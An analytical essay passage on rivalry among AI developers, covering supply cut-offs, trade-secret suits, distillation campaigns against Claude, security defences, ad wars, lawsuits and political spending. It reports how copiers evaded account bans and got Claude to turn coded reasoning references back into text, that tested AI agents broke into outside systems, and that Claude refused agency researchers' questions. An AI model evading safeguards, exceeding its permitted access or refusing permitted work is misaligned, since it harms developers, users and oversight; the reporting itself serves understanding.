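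The outcome fits the defensive explanation quite well, because OpenAI resumed supply after getting more protection. It also fits a third explanation, that OpenAI used the threat to bargain for something else. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computers to OpenAI.

The contract would help to decide between these explanations. If it lets OpenAI inspect how SpaceX handles outputs, or requires SpaceX to keep those outputs from the people who train Grok, OpenAI got the protection it said it needed. If the protections are vague and the main change is in price or computing power, bargaining is the more likely explanation. Showing that the original decision was meant to disrupt Cursor would require a forecast from August in which the cut-off was worthwhile only because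 Cursor lost users or revenue.

### Anthropic's treatment of customers with rival owners

In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power, which it preferred to keep for long-term customers.

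The purchase collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of the company. Cognition immediately announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The shortage of computing power hadn't ended in those few weeks, so Windsurf's expected owner must have mattered a good deal to Anthropic's decision. Anthropic may have feared that OpenAI would learn from Claude's use inside Windsurf, or it may have wanted OpenAI to get a weaker product for its money. OpenAI didn't yet own Windsurf, so the short notice hurt Windsurf's users more than was necessary to prevent OpenAI from learning from Claude's use.

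Anthropic then imposed two wider restrictions. In August 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal practice. In September Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. It gave legal and security reasons, and also said such companies could use Claude to build competing models.

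Anthropic did the opposite with Cursor in 2026. After SpaceX bought Cursor, Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, said Anthropic would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. SpaceX makes Grok, so Anthropic has no fixed rule against serving a customer that a rival owns.

Several differences could explain this. Claude already handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so Anthropic would have lost much more by cutting Cursor off than OpenAI lost by threatening to. OpenAI was also a closer competitor to Anthropic in 2025 than SpaceX was in 2026. By August 2026 Anthropic was renting much of its computing power from SpaceX, which could have retaliated, so the rental may have restrained Anthropic as well as SpaceX.

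Anthropic's records could show why it cut Windsurf's access. If the freed computing power went to other customers who were waiting for it, the shortage was at least part of the reason. If Anthropic discussed how the cut-off would affect the value of OpenAI's purchase, a hostile motive becomes more likely. It would also help to know whether customers of Windsurf's size with no ties to a rival lost access that summer.

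### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A company that owns a shared supplier can cut off many developers at once. Nvidia, which already sells most developers their chips, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for publishing and downloading open-weight models. Nvidia promised to leave the site open.

Nvidia has a good production reason to keep that promise. Every additional developer who can easily download a model is a possible buyer of chips, and closing the site to some developers would send them to a competing site. Other chip designers, such as AMD and Google, have the most to fear, because Nvidia could make models on the site work best on its own hardware, or use download records to see which customers were moving to a competitor's chips.

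Better performance on Nvidia's chips wouldn't prove disruption, since Nvidia would want its chips to run models well even if it had no competitors. It would be more suspicious if models ran worse on AMD's chips than before the purchase, especially if Hugging Face had turned down a fix offered by AMD's engineers.

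## Judging the contest over secrets and copied models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both refused to supply some customers, partly because they feared those customers would copy their models. When a rival copies a developer's work, the developer has less time alone in the market, so the harm from a theft depends mainly on how much sooner the rival catches up.

### What a rival can take

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model the same day, without paying for the research or training. But the thief gets only that version, and would struggle to sell it openly because the owner might recognise the model's answers.

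Source code shows how a developer trains and runs its models. Someone who steals it still has to pay for the training, and code written for one company's data centres may need a lot of work before it runs in another's. Methods are easier to move, because a researcher can remember which kind of training data worked or, almost as usefully, which expensive idea failed.

Copying a model's outputs, the answers it gives to customers, doesn't require a break-in. A developer can't keep its outputs secret because they are what it sells. In distillation, the copier sends a model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

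### What a shorter lead costs

Suppose a developer has a product that brings in $2 billion a month and that no rival can match for four months. If a theft lets a rival catch up after two months, the developer loses two months without competition, which costs it at most $4 billion. It would lose that much only if every customer left the day the rival caught up and serving them had cost nothing.

A more realistic estimate is

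loss = months lost × monthly revenue × share of customers who leave × profit per dollar of revenue

If 30% of customers leave and the developer makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar, it loses $720 million. If it also has to cut its prices by a quarter to keep the other 70%, the loss rises to $1.42 billion.

The $4 billion limit assumes that the market would look the same from the fifth month on, with or without the theft. That assumption would be wrong if customers who left early never came back, or if the rival used what it had copied to build a better model of its own. It becomes less reliable as models do more of the research.

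The thief may gain more than the owner loses, because it also saves the cost of discovering the method.

### What the courts have found

Eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly took source code and other confidential material, and xAI sued OpenAI for stealing trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, a company suing over trade secrets in California must show what the new employer did, not only what the recruits did before joining. Courts in many other places may infer that an employee will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job, but California rejects that argument.

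xAI asked for six more months to look for evidence, which the court refused. By the end, its case rested on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly revealed how xAI had trained Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without leave to amend it. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, and that passively receiving a secret would not be enough anyway. She also described some of the hiring steps that xAI complained about, such as asking a recruit about past work, as "routine", reports Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. In July xAI gave notice of appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1.04 million of its legal costs.

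These rulings leave open whether xAI lost anything. At this stage a judge asks whether the claims, if true, would amount to theft by OpenAI, so nobody had to prove what Li took or said. OpenAI may even have learned something useful without breaking the law. But xAI had several chances to describe something OpenAI did to seek out its secrets, and never did so convincingly.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, makes a stronger claim, although the two companies are competing over consumer devices, not frontier models. Apple says that Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI in January, kept an Apple laptop, used a flaw in the login system to enter Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who runs OpenAI's hardware work, told job applicants to bring parts of Apple products to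 their interviews. If this is true, OpenAI's staff actively sought Apple's secrets.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In October it agreed not to use the disputed information, after a judge said he would probably order it not to. It filed counterclaims on 27 November, which Larson describes in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*. OpenAI alleges that an employee who returned to Apple sent over a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. The trial is due to begin in July 2027, and neither company has proved any theft so far, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026).

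OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI. One supplier allegedly moved OpenAI's work to the night shift to keep it away from Apple's, which raised its cost. Apple denies trying to suppress competition. If Apple did press the supplier, it may have wanted to raise a rival's costs or to keep OpenAI's people away from unreleased Apple products in the same factory. Suppliers could help settle this by saying whether Apple wanted its work kept apart from every other customer's, as a company worried about secrecy would, or only from that of OpenAI and other competitors, as a company trying to hurt OpenAI would.

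Criminal courts require stronger proof, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them while setting up his own company in China. One employee can evidently take a great deal, but the verdict does not show that an established AI developer sent him.

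The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the amount of theft. Mondaq reports that American companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024. Companies may be using some of these suits in place of non-compete agreements, which California courts don't enforce.

### The accusations about distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its owner's terms. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing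 distillation attacks*, 2026). In September it accused more companies and gave much higher figures (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's own.

| Accused developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
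| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |

The totals can't be used to rank the companies, because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's daily rate, for instance, was a little over half of Alibaba's. Lawfare reports that Anthropic gave US lawmakers a separate figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That figure overlaps with the one in the table. Not every exchange extracted something new, since Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

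Anthropic says the accused companies, which it doesn't serve, reached Claude through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. Many of the companies wanted the reasoning Claude works through before it answers. Anthropic gives programmers a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions.

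Anthropic also alleges that these two companies secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, Moonshot was selling a competitor's product under its own name as well as learning from it.

Anthropic's evidence includes internet addresses, shared payment methods, and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, and those restrictions would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

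The accusations gained support in September, when three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They presumably relied partly on American developers' own records, so their advisory is not fully independent of the accusers.

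None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's government has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

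Critics also object that American developers trained their models on books and websites without permission. That weakens the developers' moral complaint but doesn't affect whether their accusations are true. Companies outside China also train on competitors' outputs. Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's, and Tom's Hardware relays a claim that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. Moonshot lets anyone download that model, so Thinking Machines may have had permission.

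Distilling a model against its owner's terms counts here as theft and not as disruption, though a court might see only a broken contract.

### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy but thinks distillation may let a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing power. In one test, DeepSeek's R1 model was distilled into several smaller ones. The largest scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 62.1% on difficult science questions, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for R1. The smallest scored 33.8% on the science questions. Distillation also doesn't require an enormous amount of text. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

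Suppose, as an invented example, that a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and distillation makes it four times as effective. The gap in effective computing power shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If each developer's effective computing power grows tenfold every year, distillation would cut the follower's lag from twelve months to just under five, and the leader would lose about seven months of its lead. With slower growth, both lags would be longer.

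A follower can't distil a model until it has access, and then it has to train its own. Getting access takes little time. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A leader could therefore protect more of its lead by delaying a model's release than by slowing the copying afterwards, but it would earn nothing from the model while it waited.

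The American agencies give distillation more weight than Epoch AI does. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it obtained through distillation. But Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if copying had replaced their research. It also points out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to become good at reasoning.

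Epoch AI wrote in April, before the largest campaigns Anthropic reports. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large the gains were. The evidence best fits a middle view, that distillation shortens the lag considerably but followers still have to do research.

### Defence and its cost in speed

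Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. It also runs programs that look for signs of distillation, and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Banning accounts is less effective. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to a second group.

Good defences can also send a copier to another developer. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. Developers therefore have a reason to share what they know about copiers, and Anthropic says it shares technical warning signs of copying with other developers and cloud companies.

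The American agencies advise developers to check identities more strictly and to look for accounts that run continuously. They also suggest giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures are defence, but feeding a rival false answers to ruin the model it is training would be sabotage. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, and either would harm an honest customer mistaken for a copier.

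Such measures probably only delay rivals. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once someone has demonstrated an ability, others can reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Sytsma writes about keeping dangerous abilities from untrustworthy users, but the same trend reduces the commercial value of a secret. A developer should therefore spend the most on protecting its newest work.

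Model weights need a different kind of protection. RAND has proposed five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. In 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost twelve days to copy a one-terabyte file, which would give the owner time to notice. But the limit may also delay the developer's own engineers when they move a model between data centres.

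Such delays can be compared directly with theft, since both shorten the developer's lead. Suppose moving some engineers from research to security delays a developer's next model by ten days, while a theft would shorten its lead by sixty. If each day of the lead is worth the same, the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than ten sixtieths, or about 17 percentage points.

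A developer that is already behind has little lead to protect, so by this calculation it should accept hardly any delay for better security. Yet its weights could still be dangerous in the hands of criminals. Security standards that apply to every developer are useful partly because they protect people whose losses the developer wouldn't bear.

### Attacks on a rival's systems

Among these disputes, Apple's accusation against Liu comes closest to an attack on another company's computers, but the alleged aim was to copy files, not to damage anything. The trade-secret suits and distillation complaints likewise include no claim that anyone deleted a rival's data or spoiled its training runs.

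Several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. But sabotage requires a deliberate decision to harm a rival, and nothing public suggests that anyone at the developers made one.

The lack of such accusations in court should offer little comfort, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a developer might never find out that a rival had caused one of the failures. The best evidence would be records of who had access to the affected systems, which a developer would have to start keeping before it suspected anything.

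## Judging attacks on reputation, in court and in politics

AI developers mock each other in advertisements, face each other in court and fund opposing political campaigns. These attacks are legal and visible, which makes them much less risky than hacking. No developer has publicly accused another of sabotaging its training runs.

### Why open attacks are cheap

In the earlier pre-emption example, the prize was $100 billion and an attack cost $7 billion, including the expected penalty. To be worthwhile, the attack had to raise the attacker's chance of winning by at least 7 percentage points. For the same prize, a legal $20 million advertising campaign only has to raise that chance by 0.02 percentage points.

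The attacker can also hire an agency or law firm to do the work openly, and its staff don't risk prison. American competition law largely protects lobbying and genuine lawsuits, even when a company aims to hurt a competitor.

The victim of an open attack knows who is responsible and can answer the same day. If the answer wins back four fifths of what the attacker gained, the $20 million campaign has to gain 0.1 points at first to break even. The audience may also think less of the attacker. Open attacks are therefore likely to be common but individually weak.

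### Two models of negative campaigning

Election candidates face a similar choice between promoting themselves and criticising an opponent. *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) studies how they divide their effort, assuming that promotion wins voters over while an attack makes some of the opponent's supporters abstain. *Contest with Attack and Defence* (Soubeyran, 2005) explains that in this model the number who abstain is proportional to the opponent's initial support.

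Suppose A has 60% support, B has 40%, and an attack makes 5% of the target's supporters stay at home. A loses 3 percentage points when B attacks, but B loses only 2 when A attacks. This helps explain why the front-runner in a two-way contest attacks less than its opponent and promotes itself more.

In a three-way contest, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents. If A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% support, B and C can only attack A, and A can only attack B. Every attack therefore comes from the front-runner or targets them. A candidate who trails far behind and mainly acts as a spoiler only promotes themselves.

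Soubeyran defines the weaker candidate as the one with less money, and reaches a different result. Each of two candidates divides a fixed budget between improving its own image and attacking the other's. In the main example, a candidate's image is

dᵅ / (dᵅ + aᵝ)

where d is what the candidate spends on promoting itself and a is what the opponent spends on attacking it. The exponents α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive voters are to promotion and to attack. Soubeyran calls self-promotion "defence", but it would count here as production. If the budgets are equal, each candidate spends the share β/(α + β) on attack.

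If the budgets differ and α equals β, a candidate with budget B whose opponent has budget O spends this share on attack:

Bᵅ / (Bᵅ + Oᵅ)

Suppose A has $40 million, B has $10 million and α is 0.5. A spends two thirds of its budget, or $26.7 million, on attacks, while B spends one third, or $3.3 million. A already has the better image, so more promotion would add little.

Like Konrad, Soubeyran finds that attacks decrease as the number of contestants rises. In the example with N equal candidates, each spends 1/N of its budget on attacking all its opponents together, which is half with two candidates and an eighth with eight. (The paper's appendix gives 1/(N + 1), apparently because of a slip in the algebra.)

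Applied to AI developers, Skaperdas and Grofman's model predicts that a company with fewer customers will attack the leader, unless it is so far behind that it gains more by promoting only itself. Soubeyran's model predicts that the company with the most money will attack the most.

### Anthropic's advertisements and OpenAI's reply

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT. On 4 February Anthropic released four commercials that mocked advertisements in chatbot conversations, two of them for the Super Bowl four days later, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The four commercials were headlined "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and carried the message that advertisements were coming to AI but not to Claude.

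Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, reports that Anthropic spent millions of dollars on its Super Bowl campaign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest". He also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people. OpenAI's own Super Bowl commercial promoted its coding tool, Codex. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the campaign wasn't about any company but Anthropic, which is hard to believe given the timing.

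Telling people that Claude carries no advertisements is production, because it would attract customers even if ChatGPT's reputation stayed the same. A headline like "Betrayal" also attacks that reputation. If Anthropic expected the campaign to be profitable only because viewers would come to distrust ChatGPT, the extra money it spent on the attack was spent on disruption. Audience tests from before the game would show which effect Anthropic was relying on.

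Fabricated news stories also circulated online, claiming that OpenAI had changed its commercial at the last minute. It isn't clear who made them. If OpenAI had blamed Anthropic without evidence, an outsider's prank could have made the conflict worse.

The companies have also disagreed publicly about safety. In May 2025 Anthropic advertised "AI that you can trust" on billboards in San Francisco. Another slogan on them, "The one without all the drama", seemed to many people to refer to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, according to Goldman. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI executives who warn of catastrophe have "a god complex", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. Huang presumably meant Dario Amodei, but he had reason to object even if he didn't want to hurt Anthropic, because Nvidia would lose sales if such warnings slowed the industry.

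The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so either could also attack the other's revenue figures as misleading without saying anything false.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He founded xAI in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, withdrew the case that June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "stealing a charity" by setting up a for-profit business, and asked the court to undo the change.

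The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The harm he alleged had occurred before the cutoff dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, on which there was substantial evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

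OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk denied that it was a competitive tactic, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. A large donor might well sue without owning a rival company. But the verdict implies that Musk could have sued before he founded xAI, and he didn't. The delay fits OpenAI's account, though OpenAI had also become far more valuable in the meantime, which gave any donor more reason to sue.

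The remedy Musk sought is better evidence of his motive than the timing of his lawsuit. Unwinding OpenAI's for-profit business would have made it much harder for the company to raise money, whereas repaying the $38 million would hardly have affected it. But a donor who sincerely believed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission would also have wanted the business unwound. Messages showing that Musk chose between remedies based on their effect on OpenAI's fundraising would be strong evidence that he meant to disrupt the company.

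Even a failed suit can hurt the defendant. OpenAI faced the threat of a forced restructuring for almost two years, and Brockman had to acknowledge in court that his stake was worth more than $20 billion. The trial also exposed Musk to criticism. Axios notes that he asked jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit rival.

Musk's companies have other cases against OpenAI, including the trade-secret suit that a court dismissed twice. In September 2026, Apple settled a separate suit that Musk had brought against Apple and OpenAI, and the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

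### Who attacked whom

The Super Bowl dispute fits Skaperdas and Grofman's model better than Soubeyran's. At the time, OpenAI had more than 800 million users and a valuation of about $500 billion. Anthropic had far fewer users and was raising money at a reported valuation of $350 billion. Anthropic, the smaller and poorer company, attacked, while OpenAI used its airtime to promote its own product. Altman's reply fits less well if Google was the stronger of OpenAI's two main rivals, although OpenAI didn't choose its opponent because it was responding to an attack.

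Musk also sued the developer with the leading chatbot. But xAI was so far behind OpenAI that Skaperdas and Grofman would expect it to promote only itself. Musk's personal wealth may explain why he sued anyway, since money encourages attacks in Soubeyran's model. A personal grudge, which neither model includes, may also explain it.

These are only a few episodes, and they attracted attention because they were hostile. Analysts expect Anthropic to earn more than OpenAI in 2026, which allows a better test. If customers play the same role as supporters in Skaperdas and Grofman's model, OpenAI should become more aggressive towards Anthropic, and Anthropic less aggressive towards OpenAI.

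### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a network of such committees, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. These were personal gifts, not OpenAI's money.

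A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. That condition may have had little effect if the gift freed other donors' money for campaigns. *The AI industry's civil war* (Vox, 2026) puts Anthropic's contribution at $20 million by March.

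AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats this election cycle. The table shows some of the main races, using figures from Stan and from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15m for him | Bores lost |
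| Valerie Foushee's House seat, Democratic primary, March | Public First: over $1.6m for Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate, November | Committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District, November | Leading the Future's Republican arm: $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries | Moskowitz won in November |

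Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Sledge's count of the two networks' spending on him is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The group's larger aim may have been to frighten other legislators, and one primary can't show whether it did.

The results on 3 November are also weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats did well nationally, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million gift in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

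None of this spending attacked a developer directly. A lighter national rulebook would save both OpenAI and Anthropic money, so OpenAI's investors would have reason to support it even if it had no effect on Anthropic. Much of the two networks' money cancelled out, as in a Tullock contest. Some donors also gave money for broader purposes. Musk, for example, spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but we can learn little from that about his rivalry with OpenAI.

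### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most damaging political act against a developer in 2026 came from the government, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

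The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This barred Claude from the department's contracts, including the work of its contractors. The original contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but losing contractors' business could cost the company much more.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results.

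| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks from an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on risks from "any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

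The appeals court held that the second law does not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent. By 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the second law.

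Anthropic's rivals benefited. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon for classified work, and Google later accepted the use of Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". These contracts were worth having whether or not they hurt Anthropic, so they count as production. They probably also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, but that effect doesn't show that the rivals intended to hurt Anthropic. There is no public evidence that a rival asked for the designation. Lobbying for it, or for extending it to other agencies, would count as disruption.

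### Rules that burden rivals and rules that bind everyone

A developer may also support regulation because it would cost competitors more. According to Vox, critics say Anthropic does this, arguing that large developers can easily afford safety tests and compliance staff while start-ups can't. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

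The motive is clearer in the dispute over open-weight models. In July 2026 the newsletter The Peak wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying American lawmakers for tighter controls on such models, which the two companies considered too powerful to distribute freely. The chief executives of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Google's parent Alphabet supported open models. Cheap Chinese open models were winning customers who found them good enough.

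If the law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that runs its models on its own computers could comply at almost no cost, but a company whose model is already on thousands of other people's computers couldn't comply. If competition from open models forces a closed developer with $30 billion in revenue to charge 10% less than it otherwise could, and it would keep its customers at the higher price, removing open models would earn it about $3.3 billion more a year. Opponents of the controls have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run models. But Alphabet also sells closed models, so a developer's business model doesn't fully determine its position.

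The competing explanation is that developers want common rules because none of them can afford to be careful alone. Suppose two developers could each run safety tests for $200 million. If neither does, each expects to lose $300 million from accidents. A developer that tests alone would also lose $400 million of sales to its faster rival, bringing its total cost to $600 million to avoid a loss of at most $300 million, so neither tests. A rule requiring both to test would leave each $100 million better off. Supporting this rule isn't disruption, because the rival gains as well.

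Anthropic's conduct partly supports this explanation. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, citing competitive pressure and the lack of regulation. A company in that position would benefit from a rule that bound its rivals too. Anthropic also helped write AI safety laws in California and New York that apply to its own models.

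A sponsor's willingness to bear the cost is useful but inconclusive evidence, because a firm can profit from a costly rule if its rivals pay much more. Assessing this requires comparing the cost with each company's revenue and checking whether small developers are exempt. The sponsor's reaction when regulation hurts it is also useful evidence. In 2026 the government made Anthropic suspend access to two models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A developer that asked for clear rules after such an experience, and accepted that they would sometimes delay its own releases, would be more believable than one that wanted rules only for open models.

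The most informative detail of a proposal to restrict open-weight models is which models it covers. If it applies the same danger tests to open and closed models and restricts only those that fail, safety is a plausible motive. If it also restricts open models that pass those tests but take customers by being cheap, its sponsors are probably trying to weaken competitors.

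## Weighing the spending and what restrains conflict

AI developers spend far less on advertisements, lawsuits and election campaigns than on computers. How much less depends on how many chips and researchers they acquire mainly to keep them from rivals.

### The money that can be counted

Capital spending, the money spent on buildings and equipment, is the largest item. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on it in the first nine months of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the nine-month total at over $515 billion, perhaps because it treats leases differently. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

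Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs to these sums would count some money twice, because both rent computing power from some of the same companies. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's costs that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

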